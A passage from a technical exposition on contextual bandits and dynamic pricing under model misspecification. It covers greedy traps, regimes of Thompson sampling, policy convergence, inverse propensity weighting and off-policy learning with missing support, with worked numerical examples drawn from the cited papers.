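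In *Bayesian dynamic pricing policies*, Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2012) study a seller who knows that one of two demand curves is correct, but not which. In their linear example, a customer buys at price p with probability 1.4 − 0.9p under the first curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the second. The best price is 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second. At a price of 1, both curves give a probability of 0.5, so the seller can't learn which is correct from whether customers buy. If she gives the second curve a probability of 0.67, she maximises expected revenue by charging 1. Her belief then never changes, so she keeps charging that price.

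Harrison and colleagues prove that a greedy seller's belief in this example can approach 0.67 from either side but never cross it. A seller who starts at 0.5 therefore never learns the truth if the second curve is correct. If the first is correct, her chance of getting stuck is one half by their formula. In simulations, the average loss after 500 customers was about 27 times the ideal revenue from one customer, and it was still growing linearly.

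The trap depends on the shape of the curves. In another example, with two S-shaped curves, the uninformative price is 0.95. The greedy price jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief passes 0.54, so she never charges 0.95, and she learns quickly.

*Learning to bid and bundle* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows the same problem in online advertising with a simulated florist, who bids for clicks on search advertisements without knowing how clicks respond to the bid. When the florist bids zero, some customers still arrive through ordinary search results, but they provide no information about paid clicks, so the florist's beliefs about paid clicks don't change. Mohammadi tested this with a deliberately pessimistic prior, which gave a 98% probability to a click curve on which bidding is pointless, although bidding was in fact profitable. A planner that acted on its average beliefs never bid in any of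 200 runs of 1,000 seasons, and it lost $465 of a possible $826 each season.

Thompson sampling escaped the trap because it sometimes drew a model that favoured bidding. When it drew one model per season, 2% of its draws favoured bidding, and it first bid after 51 seasons on average. When it drew a new model in each of a season's 20 periods, it first bid in about the third season. These results come from an illustrative calibration that uses no retailer's data, and the trap occurred only with the pessimistic prior. With a uniform prior and a strong market, the greedy planner kept bidding and lost $11 over 500 seasons, while Thompson sampling lost $25.

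### What a wrong model adds

In all of these pricing and advertising examples, the truth is among the models that the decision-maker considers, and the decision-maker keeps some doubt even when stuck. The belief of Harrison's seller stays at 67%, and the florist's 2% doubt never shrinks because no data arrive that could reduce it. An algorithm can use that doubt to escape the trap. Harrison and colleagues let the seller charge an experimental price whenever her belief comes close to 67%, and prove that her total loss then stays below a fixed limit however many customers arrive.

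Upper confidence bound rules use doubt in a similar way. Write U(x, a) for the score of arm a in context x and b(x, a) for its bonus. Let a\* be the best arm and a the arm that the algorithm chooses. If every true mean lies within the bonus of its prediction, then

μ(x, a\*) ≤ U(x, a\*) ≤ U(x, a) ≤ μ(x, a) + 2b(x, a)

The first inequality holds because the best arm's score is at least its true mean, and the second because the algorithm picks the highest score. The third holds because the chosen arm's prediction exceeds its true mean by at most its bonus. The loss in a round is therefore at most twice the chosen arm's bonus. A large loss requires a large bonus, and choosing the arm shrinks its bonus, so with a correct model the algorithm makes large mistakes only while it is still learning from them.

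The first inequality fails for arm B. At x = 1, B's true mean is 1.0 and its score is 0.22. The algorithm chooses A, whose bonus shrinks towards zero, and loses 0.5 every time.

LinUCB can correct the error if it has the correct model. Suppose B's model has a third feature, equal to x − 0.5 above the bend and 0 below it. The 1,000 logged trials provide no information about this feature's coefficient, so the bonus at x = 1 rises from 0.39 to 1.24. B's score becomes 1.07, and LinUCB tries B once its estimate of A's reward is reasonably accurate. On average, five trials at x = 1 are enough to raise the prediction there above 0.5. More trials at low x would not have removed the uncertainty, because the bonus at x = 1 stays above 1.18 until LinUCB tries B above the bend.

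The greedy rule stays trapped with either model, while LinUCB escapes only with the correct one. The straight-line model uses trials at low x to predict rewards at high x, which removes the uncertainty that would have made LinUCB explore. Linear Thompson sampling has the same problem. The florist's chance of drawing a model that favours bidding stayed at 2%, but here the chance of drawing a line that puts B ahead at x = 1 starts at about 3 in 10¹⁷ and falls with every further trial of B at low x.

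A wrong model can also make the data favour the wrong answer, whereas a decoy fits the results from the chosen arm only as well as the truth does. In the earlier example with true means of 0.5 and 0.8, Thompson sampling would escape the decoy because trials of arm 1 leave the odds between the two functions unchanged. The algorithm therefore keeps trying arm 2 occasionally, and those trials favour the true function.

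If we replace the true function with one whose means are 0.3 and 0.8, neither candidate is correct, though the new function still ranks arm 2 first. Each trial of arm 1 now lowers the new function's log odds by 0.02 on average, because the other function predicts arm 1's mean reward exactly. After 500 trials of arm 1, the odds have typically shifted by a factor of about 22,000 towards the function that ranks the arms wrongly. Each trial of arm 2 shifts the odds the other way by a larger amount on average, but the algorithm tries arm 2 less and less often.

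Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call this the self-confirming regime, in which data from the arm each model ranks first favour that model. They analyse Thompson sampling with two arms, two candidate models and no contexts, and prove that in this regime the posterior eventually settles on one of the models, with chance in the early rounds determining which. If it settles on the model that ranks the arms wrongly, regret grows linearly. In the example, the regret is then 0.3 per round, although the other model's only error is predicting 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the worse arm.

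## Does a misspecified bandit always settle on one policy?

The algorithm that avoids arm B at high x keeps the same policy forever. Other misspecified bandits find the best policy and then drift away from it, or switch between good and bad policies indefinitely. The step-function example from Krishnamurthy and colleagues can produce either pattern, depending on the algorithm.

### Drifting away from the best policy

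In that example, arm 1's mean reward steps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, and arm 2's is 0.5 everywhere. LinUCB came close to the best linear approximation and then moved away from it, because a nearly perfect policy rarely tries arm 1 when x is below 0.5. Noise does not explain this, since the rewards had a variance of only 0.01 and regret still rose when averaged over 100 simulations.

The best straight line through a step is a compromise between the zeros on the left and the ones on the right. With fewer zeros in the data, the line rises and flattens, and crosses 0.5 too far to the left.

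The slope of arm 1's line depends on the share of zeros in its data. If an algorithm always chooses arm 1 above 0.5 and chooses it with probability q below 0.5, then with enough data, least squares gives the line a slope of 24q/((1 + q)² + 12q). The last column of the table shows the loss per round of a greedy policy that uses this line.

| Chance of trying arm 1 below x = 0.5 | Fitted line for arm 1 | Greedy policy picks arm 1 | Loss per round |
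|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 + 1.5x | above 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.18 + 1.45x | above 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 1.25x | above 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 + 1.00x | above 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 + 0.70x | above 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1 | everywhere | 0.25 |

When q is below about 0.04, the line is above 0.5 in every context. The best policy has q = 0, so the data it collects produce the worst line in the table.

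LinUCB need not end up in the bottom row, because it keeps all its past data and its mistakes add new rewards of 0. When the crossing point moves left of 0.5, the algorithm starts choosing arm 1 in contexts just below 0.5 and receives 0 there, which pulls the line down again. For a greedy algorithm that keeps all its data, the two effects balance when it chooses arm 1 above x ≈ 0.42. Data from that range give the line −0.02 + 1.24x, which crosses 0.5 at 0.42, so refitting leaves the policy unchanged. This policy loses about 0.04 per round. LinUCB should end near the same point, since its bonuses shrink as data accumulate. Its regret is still linear, but much smaller than the 0.25 per round it would lose if all its data came from the best policy.

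### Cycling between a good policy and a bad one

In their paper on offline regression oracles, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran FALCON+ 50 times on the same mean rewards, with a noise variance of 1. FALCON+ works in epochs that double in length. For each epoch it fits a linear model to the data from the previous epoch alone. If â is the arm with the highest prediction in context x, it chooses each other arm a with probability

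1 / (K + γ·[f̂(x, â) − f̂(x, a)])

and otherwise chooses â. The number γ grows from epoch to epoch, so the algorithm explores less and less. At x = 0.25, for instance, the best linear approximation puts arm 1 behind arm 2 by 0.375. FALCON+ would then try arm 1 there 17% of the time with γ = 10, 2.5% with γ = 100 and 0.3% with γ = 1,000.

For about the first seven epochs, FALCON+ chose almost at random, and its fitted lines were close to the best linear approximation. By epoch 8, γ was large enough for it to follow nearly the best policy. The data from epoch 8 therefore contained few trials of arm 1 below 0.5, and the model for epoch 9 was very different from the best linear approximation. FALCON+ made many mistakes with that model, but they gave it data on arm 1 below 0.5 again. The model for epoch 10 was good, and the cycle repeated. Single runs swung between very low and very high regret,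 while the average regret over the 50 runs fell at first and later rose.

Unlike arm B, arm 1 is overrated after a good epoch, so FALCON+ tries it and corrects the line. With the corrected line, FALCON+ again avoids arm 1 where the reward is 0.

A greedy algorithm that kept only the last epoch's data, and already knew arm 2's mean, would alternate between losing nothing in one epoch and losing 0.25 per round in the next. Each epoch is as long as all earlier ones together, so the algorithm's average loss since the start would keep swinging between about 0.08 and 0.17 per round instead of converging. The same greedy rule settles at 0.42 if it keeps all its data, so in this example the cycling comes from discarding old data as well as from the wrong model. Both papers propose algorithms that limit the damage.

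### The same algorithm, two opposite policies

Guo and Xu constructed a case in which repeated runs of LinUCB end with opposite policies. The context is either −4 or 1, with equal probability. Arm G (good) has a mean reward of 1/2 in both contexts and arm P (poor) has a mean of 1/12 in both, so the best policy is to choose G every time. But the algorithm predicts each arm's reward as θ·x, without an intercept, and a line through the origin cannot take the same positive value at −4 and at 1.

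No model in this class gives the best policy. A model ranks G first at x = 1 only if θ_G > θ_P, and at x = −4 only if −4θ_G > −4θ_P, which means θ_G < θ_P. Apart from ties, every model therefore picks the wrong arm in one of the two contexts. Each mistake lowers the expected reward by 1/2 − 1/12 = 5/12, so the loss is 5/24, or about 0.21, per round on average, the same as for choosing at random.

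Suppose the algorithm chooses G at x = 1 and P at x = −4. All of G's data lie at x = 1, where its mean reward is 1/2, so the fitted θ_G is 1/2. All of P's data lie at x = −4, where its mean reward is 1/12, so −4θ_P = 1/12 and θ_P = −1/48. The opposite policy, which chooses P at x = 1 and G at x = −4, gives θ_G = −1/8 and θ_P = 1/12 by the same steps.

| Policy that collects the data | θ_G | θ_P | Predictions at x = 1 | Predictions at x = −4 |
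|---|---|---|---|---|
| G at 1, P at −4 | 1/2 | −1/48 | G 0.50, P −0.02 | G −2.00, P 0.08 |
| P at 1, G at −4 | −1/8 | 1/12 | G −0.13, P 0.08 | G 0.50, P −0.33 |

In each row, the policy already chooses the arm with the higher prediction, so both policies are self-confirming. The predictions are exactly right for the arm the algorithm chooses in each context and too low for the arm it avoids.

Guo and Xu ran LinUCB 2,500 times for 10,000 rounds each, giving every arm at least a 0.01 probability of being chosen. At the end, the fitted slopes clustered around two separate values across the runs, and so did the probability of choosing an arm at x = −4. Neither distribution had two peaks when the algorithm chose arms at random.

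The minimum of 0.01 is too small to change the ranking in the first row, because it lowers θ_G only from 0.50 to about 0.41. By the same calculation, the first policy would stop reproducing itself only if the algorithm chose the lower-ranked arm at least about 23% of the time. The second policy keeps reproducing itself under any amount of random choice, because even a model fitted to data from uniformly random choices ranks P first at x = 1 and G first at x = −4.

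The example is artificial, since adding an intercept would make the model correct. Guo and Xu also designed two environments where noisy contexts cause the misspecification, and the ridge estimates under common algorithms again oscillated or approached several limits.

### Policy convergence

A policy converges, in Guo and Xu's definition, if there is one fixed policy π̄ such that

π_t(a | x_t, history) − π̄(a | x_t) → 0 in probability

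for every arm a. Since π̄ must be the same in every run, LinUCB fails this condition in the two-context example even if each single run settles down. This matters for anyone who wants to learn something from the trial afterwards. Two teams could run identical trials and come to opposite conclusions about who should get which treatment. Standard confidence intervals can also fail: in the 2,500 runs, even an estimator that Guo and Xu weighted to correct for unequal propensities was far from normally distributed.

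A policy converges, even if the reward model is wrong, when two conditions hold. The statistics the algorithm uses, such as its fitted coefficients, must approach a single limit, and the choice probabilities must change continuously with those statistics near the limit. Epsilon-greedy, upper confidence bound and Thompson sampling algorithms that ignore the context all converge if one arm is best on average and every arm keeps a minimum probability of being chosen.

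With a linear model, the coefficients can only converge to a fixed point, where collecting data with those coefficients and refitting the model gives the same coefficients back. Guo and Xu prove that ridge estimates cannot converge if no fixed point exists, provided that the choice probabilities are continuous and always positive. In the two-context example, the problem is instead that LinUCB has two fixed points.

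Smoother choice rules can remove the extra fixed point. Boltzmann exploration chooses each arm with probability proportional to exp(prediction/τ), where τ is the temperature. Choices are nearly random when τ is high and nearly greedy when it is low. Guo and Xu prove that with ridge estimates and a minimum probability for every arm, the policy converges whenever τ is large enough, whatever the shape of the true reward function. The threshold they prove sufficient is extremely conservative. For the two-context example with a minimum probability of 0.01, it exceeds 1.7 million, which makes the arms almost equally likely to be chosen.

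Solving the fixed-point equations directly gives a far lower threshold of about τ = 0.36, above which there is only one fixed point. With τ = 0.4, the algorithm would choose G 72% of the time at x = −4 and 44% at x = 1. It would lose about 0.175 per round, slightly less than the 0.21 that LinUCB loses at either of its limits. Two teams running this version could expect the same result, but it would still favour the wrong arm at x = 1.

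### Three regimes for Thompson sampling

Dai and colleagues show how to predict which pattern will occur with Thompson sampling in the simplest setting, which has two arms, two candidate models and no contexts. If both models rank the same arm first, the algorithm always chooses that arm, and its regret depends only on whether that arm is actually better. The other cases arise when the models disagree, with model V ranking arm 1 first and model W ranking arm 2 first.

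Write Δ₁ for the average change in the log odds of V against W after a trial of arm 1, and Δ₂ for the average change after a trial of arm 2. For normal rewards with variance 1,

Δᵢ = ½·[(gᵢ − wᵢ)² − (gᵢ − vᵢ)²]

where gᵢ is the true mean of arm i, and vᵢ and wᵢ are the means under the two models. Δᵢ is positive if V is closer to the truth for that arm. The signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ determine the regime. In the simulations that Dai and colleagues ran for these cases, V has means of 1 and −1, W has means of −1 and 1, and only the truth varies:

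| Regime | Signs | True means | Δ₁ and Δ₂ | Long-run behaviour | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −0.4 | settles on V or W by chance | 0 or 0.4 |
| Uniform dominance | both the same | 0.7 and −0.7 | 1.4 and 1.4 | settles on V | 0 |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4 and 1.2 | never settles | 0.1 |

In 300 simulated runs of 500 rounds for each case, the posteriors behaved as the theorems predict.

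In the self-confirming regime, each model tends to gain probability when the algorithm tries the arm that model ranks first. With the values in the table, the average change in the log odds is zero when V has a probability of 0.25. V tends to gain probability above that point and lose it below, though a few unusual rewards early on can move the posterior from one side to the other. A theorem by Dai and colleagues shows that the chance of settling on V depends on the starting belief, so 0.25 can only be the tipping point, although their appendix gives it as the chance of settling on V.

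The self-defeating regime reverses the feedback. If V becomes more probable, the algorithm chooses arm 1 more often, and the results count against V. If W becomes more probable, trials of arm 2 count against W. The posterior keeps moving between the two models, even with unlimited data. Its fluctuations do have a stable long-run distribution, from which the regret follows. Since the log odds neither rise nor fall in the long run, the share α of rounds spent on arm 1 must satisfy

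α·Δ₁ + (1 − α)·Δ₂ = 0

This gives α = 0.75 for the values in the table. The algorithm chooses the worse arm in the remaining quarter of rounds and loses 0.4 each time, or 0.1 per round on average.

Under uniform dominance, one model fits better whichever arm the algorithm tries, so the posterior always settles on that model. Dai and colleagues list a regret of zero for this regime, but that is correct only if the better-fitting model also ranks the arms correctly. Suppose the true means are 0.5 and 0.6, V has means of 0.5 and 0.4, and W has means of 0 and 1. Only W ranks the arms correctly, but V is closer to the truth for both arms. Thompson sampling therefore settles on V and always chooses arm 1, with a regret of 0.1 per round.

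A correct model rules out the self-confirming and self-defeating regimes. If V were true, neither Δ₁ nor Δ₂ could be negative, because on average no model fits the data from any arm better than the true one.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium and the cycling monopolist

Economists have a general concept for the states in which a misspecified learner can settle. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo introduced Berk–Nash equilibrium in 2016. It consists of an action and a belief such that:

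- the action is the best one according to the belief;
- the belief contains only those models that come closest to the truth on the data which the action generates.

The belief can be badly wrong about actions the learner never takes. It can even be wrong about the action the learner does take, as long as no other available model fits better.

Dai and colleagues show that both outcomes of the self-confirming regime are Berk–Nash equilibria. If closeness means squared error and a policy replaces the single action, the definition also covers Guo and Xu's two limits, the greedy algorithm that chooses arm 1 above 0.42, and the algorithm that avoids arm B. The self-defeating regime has no equilibrium in which the learner is certain of one model. Dai and colleagues credit the economist Yaw Nyarko with first identifying this regime's endless cycling, in a 1991 paper about a monopolist with a misspecified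 model of demand.

Their pricing example shows how a seller can end up in a cycle. Suppose a seller believes that each $1 increase in price lowers demand by 1 unit, when it actually lowers demand by 2. She considers two demand curves, 4 − p and 2 − p, where p is the price, while true demand is 4.5 − 2p. Revenue is highest at a price of 2 under the first curve and at a price of 1 under the second.

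| Price | True demand | Demand under 4 − p | Demand under 2 − p | Closer curve | Best price under that curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 − p | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 − p | 2 |

Charging either price produces evidence for the curve under which the other price is better. If the seller uses Thompson sampling, she charges each price half the time in the long run. Her average revenue is 1.75, but it would be 2.5 if she always charged 1.

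Dai and colleagues show that a seller who instead overestimates how strongly customers react to price cannot fall into this cycle, though she may settle on the wrong price. The seller in the example cycles partly because she considers only two curves. If she could fit any intercept and always charged the price that looked best, she would settle at 1.5 and earn 2.25, fairly close to the maximum of about 2.53.

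Cycling among all the candidate models should be rare if there are many of them. It requires beliefs that give every model some probability and at which the evidence, on average, favors no model over another. Dai and colleagues calculate that if the average effects of the evidence on the log odds are independent random draws, equally likely to be positive or negative, such beliefs exist with probability 2^(1−M) for M models. That is 1 in 2 for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. The algorithm can still eliminate most of the models and then cycle among the few that remain.

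## How often does a bandit recover from an unrepresentative start, and does reweighting help?

A linear algorithm cannot recover from the log in the two-arm example. When the starting data are random, some runs do recover. Dimakopoulou and colleagues measured the share that do in the 2017 version of their paper, using a simulation in which all the first observations come from one small, misleading region of contexts.

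### Fifty observations from a flat patch

Each context consists of two covariates, x₀ and x₁, with independent standard normal distributions. Define

h = ½(x₀ + 1)² + ½(x₁ + 1)²

which grows with distance from the point (−1, −1). The mean reward is h for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and 2 − h for arm 2. Arm 0 is therefore best where h is above 1, which covers about 65% of contexts, and arm 2 is best elsewhere. Averaged over all contexts, arm 0 earns 2, arm 1 earns 1 and arm 2 earns 0.

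The algorithm starts with 50 observations, each with a randomly chosen arm. All 50 contexts lie in a small square where both covariates are between −1.15 and −0.85. In that square h never exceeds 0.0225, so arm 0 seems to give a reward of about 0 and arm 2 about 2, the reverse of their overall averages, and no arm's reward seems to depend on the context. The next 500 contexts come from the full distribution in batches of 10, and the algorithm refits its models between batches.

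The best policy earns a reward of about 2.36 per round, and the best policy that never uses arm 0 earns half of that.

The experiment compared Thompson sampling with an upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. Both used ridge regression and measured uncertainty with the bootstrap. In one condition the reward model was correct, with linear and squared terms. In the other it had only linear terms, and a run counted as a success if it found the best assignment that linear models allow. The best linear approximation is 2 + x₀ + x₁ for arm 0, 1 for arm 1 and −x₀ − x₁ for arm 2, so this assignment chooses arm 0 wherever x₀ + x₁ is above −1 and arm 2 elsewhere. It is quite good, earning about 2.18 per round.

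### Why Thompson sampling recovers more often

UCB is deterministic, and its scores change little between similar contexts. The arm with the highest score in one context usually has the highest score in neighbouring ones too, so UCB gives whole regions of the context space to a single arm. Thompson sampling makes a new random draw for each context, so two similar people in the same batch can get different arms.

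Near the context (1, 1), arm 0 actually earns 4 and arm 2 earns −2. Suppose the starting data produce fits that predict constant rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for arms 0, 1 and 2. With a noise variance of 0.01, as in the paper's later version, ordinary least squares gives each prediction there a standard error of about 0.8. UCB's exploration bonuses are nearly equal because all arms were tried about equally often in the same square at the start, so UCB picks arm 2 every time. Thompson sampling would pick arm 0 in about 2% of cases. The actual chance is probably lower, because a ridge penalty shrinks the standard errors.

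In the run that Dimakopoulou and colleagues illustrate for the linear model, UCB and Thompson sampling both first assigned most contexts to arm 2 and a few to arm 1. Once the data showed that arm 2 was bad in some region, both switched to arm 1 there, although arm 0 was the best choice. UCB never tried arm 0, and Thompson sampling tried it too few times in the second batch to correct the estimate.

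### The success rates

*Estimation Considerations in Contextual Bandits* reports the share of 100 runs that succeeded within 500 rounds. In *Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits*, Dimakopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2018) repeated the simulation over 10,000 rounds with slightly different versions of the algorithms. "Weighted" refers to inverse propensity weighting.

| Algorithm | Correct model, 500 rounds | Correct model, 10,000 rounds | Linear model, 500 rounds | Linear model, 10,000 rounds |
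|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 66% | 84% | 38% | 39% |
| UCB | 48% | 51% | 29% | 29% |
| Weighted Thompson sampling | 75% | 92% | 47% | 58% |
| Weighted UCB | 52% | 79% | 29% | 30% |

With the linear model and no weighting, running twenty times as many rounds made almost no difference, so the failed runs seem to be stuck rather than slow. The 29% of UCB runs that succeeded presumably started with noise that made the fitted models favour arm 0 in some contexts.

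Even with the correct model, about half of the unweighted UCB runs did not find the best policy within 10,000 rounds. Dimakopoulou and colleagues attribute this to biased coefficients and to estimated uncertainty that was too low to make UCB explore arm 0. The ridge penalty is a likely cause. The starting data contain almost no information about slopes or curvature, so the penalty pulls those coefficients towards zero in every bootstrap refit. The refits therefore give similar estimates, which makes the estimated uncertainty low.

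With 100 runs, each percentage has a standard error of up to 5 points. If the runs were independent, the difference between 66% and 48% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the improvement from 38% to 47% with weighting could be. In the longer simulation, weighting raised the rate from 39% to 58%, which makes a real benefit more likely, but weighted Thompson sampling with the linear model still failed in 42% of runs.

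### How inverse propensity weighting works

Inverse propensity weighting makes the data for an arm resemble what a random trial would have produced. The algorithm records the propensity of each choice, gives the observation a weight of one over that propensity, and fits the model by minimising

Σᵢ wᵢ·(rᵢ − xᵢ′θ)², with wᵢ = 1/π(aᵢ | xᵢ)

If an arm has a propensity of 0.1 in some context, one case in ten gets that arm, and reweighting counts that case ten times. On average, every context then counts once, however often the policy chose the arm.

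In the step-function example, an algorithm that tried arm 1 only 10% of the time below x = 0.5 fitted the line 0.21 + 1.00x and switched arms too early, at x = 0.29. In 1,000 rounds it would have about 500 trials of arm 1 above 0.5 and 50 below. Weighting each trial below 0.5 by 10 makes those 50 count as much as the 500 above. The fit then becomes the best linear approximation, −0.25 + 1.5x, and the policy switches arms at the correct point, 0.5.

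The cost is variance. If every reward has noise variance σ², a weighted average of rewards has variance

σ²·Σwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)²

which is smallest when all weights are equal. The last column of the table shows how many equally weighted trials would give an average of the same precision.

| Chance of trying arm 1 below x = 0.5 | Trials below | Weight of each | Trials in total | Equivalent number of trials |
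|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 2 | 750 | 667 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 550 | 182 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 100 | 505 | 20 |

In the last row, five observations determine half of the average, so a single unusual reward can change it a lot. A common remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the weight in the last row falls from 100 to 10, and the average becomes as precise as one from about 300 trials. But the five low trials now count as only 50, so the fitted line goes back to 0.21 + 1.00x and the bias returns.

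Another way to limit the variance is to make the propensities vary less. Dimakopoulou and colleagues simulated this with 60 covariates, of which only two mattered for the choice of arm. Another 33 raised or lowered the rewards of all arms equally. On randomly assigned data, ridge regression predicted rewards about as well as the lasso, whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. In a Thompson sampling bandit, however, the lasso had clearly lower regret. Ridge regression let all the irrelevant covariates influence the choice of arm, which made the propensities more extreme and the later estimates noisier.

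### Weights cannot replace missing trials

Suppose the pilot study behind arm B's log chose between A and B by coin toss for people with x below 0.5 and gave everyone else A. Each trial of B then has a propensity of ½ and a weight of 2. Doubling every term in the sum does not change which line minimises it, so the weighted fit is still 0.6 − 0.8x and predicts −0.2 at x = 1. Above 0.5, B's propensity is zero, so there are no trials of B to reweight.

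Weighted UCB has the same problem in the warm-start simulation. Given the data so far, UCB's propensities are all zero or one, so Dimakopoulou and colleagues had to estimate them. They treated the order in which contexts arrived as random and used a logistic regression to estimate the probability of choosing each arm given the context. These estimates are positive everywhere, even where UCB would never choose the arm. But with the linear model, UCB typically had no trials of arm 0 outside the starting square. The trials inside it had almost the same context and so almost the same weight, so the fit stayed flat and the success rate remained at 29%.

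With the correct model, UCB tried arm 0 a few times outside the square in the first batch. Weighting gave those trials more influence, and in the illustrated run UCB eventually found the best policy, which it never did without weights.

Thompson sampling has real propensities, but they are hard to compute exactly. The researchers approximated them by repeatedly picking a past batch at random, drawing rewards from that batch's posterior and recording how often each arm had the highest draw. Averaging over batches also keeps the propensities away from zero and one.

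### Balanced linear bandits

*Balanced Linear Contextual Bandits* builds the weights into LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling. It proves that, up to logarithmic factors, regret is of order √(T·d·K) for the UCB version and d·√(K·T^(1+ε)/ε) for Thompson sampling, where ε is a small positive constant. These rates essentially match those of the unweighted algorithms. The proofs assume that mean rewards are linear, so they show that weighting does little harm when the model is right, but they do not cover the misspecified case that weighting was meant to address.

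The evidence that reweighting helps is experimental. Dimakopoulou and colleagues turned 300 public classification data sets into bandit problems, in which the features are the context, each class is an arm, and the reward is 1 for picking the correct class. Weighting improved both Thompson sampling and UCB overall. Weighted Thompson sampling did best, but weighted UCB still did worse than unweighted Thompson sampling.

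Most of these problems were small. Of the 300 data sets, 210 had at most 1,000 observations and 243 had only two classes. The researchers also shuffled each data set, so no run began with unrepresentative contexts. Some of the weighted algorithms' advantage may come from having an extra setting to tune, the clipping threshold. Weighted Thompson sampling could use the best of 12 combinations of three exploration constants and four thresholds, while the unweighted version had only the three constants to choose from.

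### Valid estimates from a misspecified bandit

Guo and Xu use the same weights to analyse the data after a trial. The target is the best linear approximation for each arm, θ\*, or another quantity defined by an average over the whole population. In the 2025 version of their paper, they prove that the weighted estimate approaches θ\* with a normally distributed error under two main conditions. Every propensity must stay above some fixed positive number, and the policy must converge in the sense of the previous section. The error then shrinks like 1/√T. For a linear fit, its variance is governed by

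Σ⁻¹ · E[ (r − x′θ\*)²·xx′ / π̄(a | x) ] · Σ⁻¹

where Σ is the average of xx′ and π̄ is the policy's limit. The propensity in the denominator makes rarely tried contexts dominate the variance. The squared term contains the line's own error as well as noise, so a poor linear approximation also widens the intervals.

Guo and Xu simulated five environments, with each algorithm's propensities at 0.05 or higher. The weighted intervals mostly covered the target at the stated rate, but in the two environments with nonlinear rewards, the 95% intervals for some algorithms covered it only about 90% of the time.

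The 2026 version relaxes both conditions. Propensities may now shrink over time, provided that

r_t / π_t(a | x_t, history) − ρ(a, x_t) → 0

in mean absolute value, for some fixed sequence r_t and some fixed function ρ. In other words, exploration of an arm may fade, but it must fade at a predictable rate in every context. The theorem covers propensities that fall as slowly as a constant or almost as fast as 1/t. Precision suffers, though. If the propensity falls like 1/√t, the error shrinks only like T^(−1/4), and an interval ten times narrower takes 10,000 times as many rounds instead of 100 times.

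*Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) takes another approach and defines the target using a fixed evaluation policy. According to Guo and Xu, this approach can handle policies that never converge, but it needs propensities bounded away from zero, good estimates of how the model's errors vary with context, and either extra data or a way to split the trial into independent parts.

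The algorithm can also use the weighted estimates to choose arms during the trial. Guo and Xu show that an epsilon-greedy algorithm that does this converges to the policy implied by the best linear approximation if its exploration rate stays positive and ties are rare. In the step-function example, the algorithm would therefore settle on the best policy, apart from random exploration, instead of drifting away from it. In the two-context example with arms G and P, weighting would lead every run to the same policy, but that policy would still lose about 0.21 per round because reweighting the data does not add a better model to the class.

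### When some arms have no data

Many systems have to learn from logs in which some propensities are exactly zero. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study what happens when someone uses such a log to choose a new policy. The usual method estimates a policy's value by averaging

π(aᵢ | xᵢ)/π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ) · rᵢ

over the log, where π₀ is the policy that collected the data and π is the new one. If π chooses an arm in a context where π₀ never did, that choice contributes nothing to the average. The method therefore treats its reward as 0, and more data does not change this.

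Whether this makes a policy look too good or too bad depends on the reward scale. In Sachdeva and colleagues' example, rewards run from −1 to 0, with 0 being the best. A good policy has a value of −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy makes 60% of its choices where the log has no data, those choices may be scored as 0, and the bad policy can look as good as the good one even with unlimited data.

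With arm B, the bias goes the other way. The best policy chooses B at high x and earns about 0.58 per round, but the pilot log has no data on B there. The estimate for this policy is therefore only 0.35, and always choosing A appears better at 0.5.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three responses:

- Restrict the arms, so that the new policy may choose an arm only where the old one sometimes did.
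- Extrapolate, by filling in a reward for the missing cases. This can be the lowest possible reward or the prediction of a reward model.
- Restrict the policies to those that make at most a share κ of their choices where the log has no data.

The third response requires an estimate of the share of unsupported choices, which can be calculated from the weights. The ratios π/π₀ average 1 when the policy has full support, and otherwise fall short of 1 by exactly that share. For the best policy in the arm B example, the ratios would average about 0.69, so about 31% of its choices have no data behind them. The ratios can't be used to estimate what rewards those choices would bring.

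Sachdeva and colleagues tested the three approaches on image-classification data and credit-card data, setting every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Restricting the arms did poorly, probably because it ruled out many of the best choices. Restricting the policies did well on both data sets, as did a doubly robust method, which uses weighted observations to correct a reward model's predictions. Where an arm has no observations, the method can't correct the predictions and relies entirely on the model. When the researchers made the reward model worse by removing some of its input features, the doubly robust method also did worse, while policy restriction was unaffected. They recommend policy restriction, especially when the reward model is in doubt.

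None of these approaches would discover that B is best at high x. The first forbids B there, and the second predicts a low reward for B whether it uses the worst case or the fitted line. The third would allow B in a limited share of contexts, but the log contains no evidence for using it at high x.

Later papers mostly look for a better basis for extrapolation. The need grows with the number of arms, because reward models then risk large extrapolation errors and importance weights become extremely variable (*On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, 2026). *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions* (Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) considers arms that the log never contains in any context, such as a new thumbnail for a film, and describes each arm by its features. Even if no logged thumbnail shows a man and a woman with a large title at the bottom,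 each of those features may appear in some logged thumbnail.

A simple version of Kishimoto and colleagues' method adds up the separate effects of the features, which fails if the features interact. They therefore allow some interactions, which requires data on the relevant combinations. In their experiments, the method picked good new arms, which existing methods could hardly do. It still depends on the assumed form of the reward being right for untried combinations.

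*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) addresses new arms and fully deterministic logs by using data from other domains, where the distributions of contexts and rewards may differ. For arm B, this would require finding another population where people with high x had received it, and deciding how far their responses apply to the original population.

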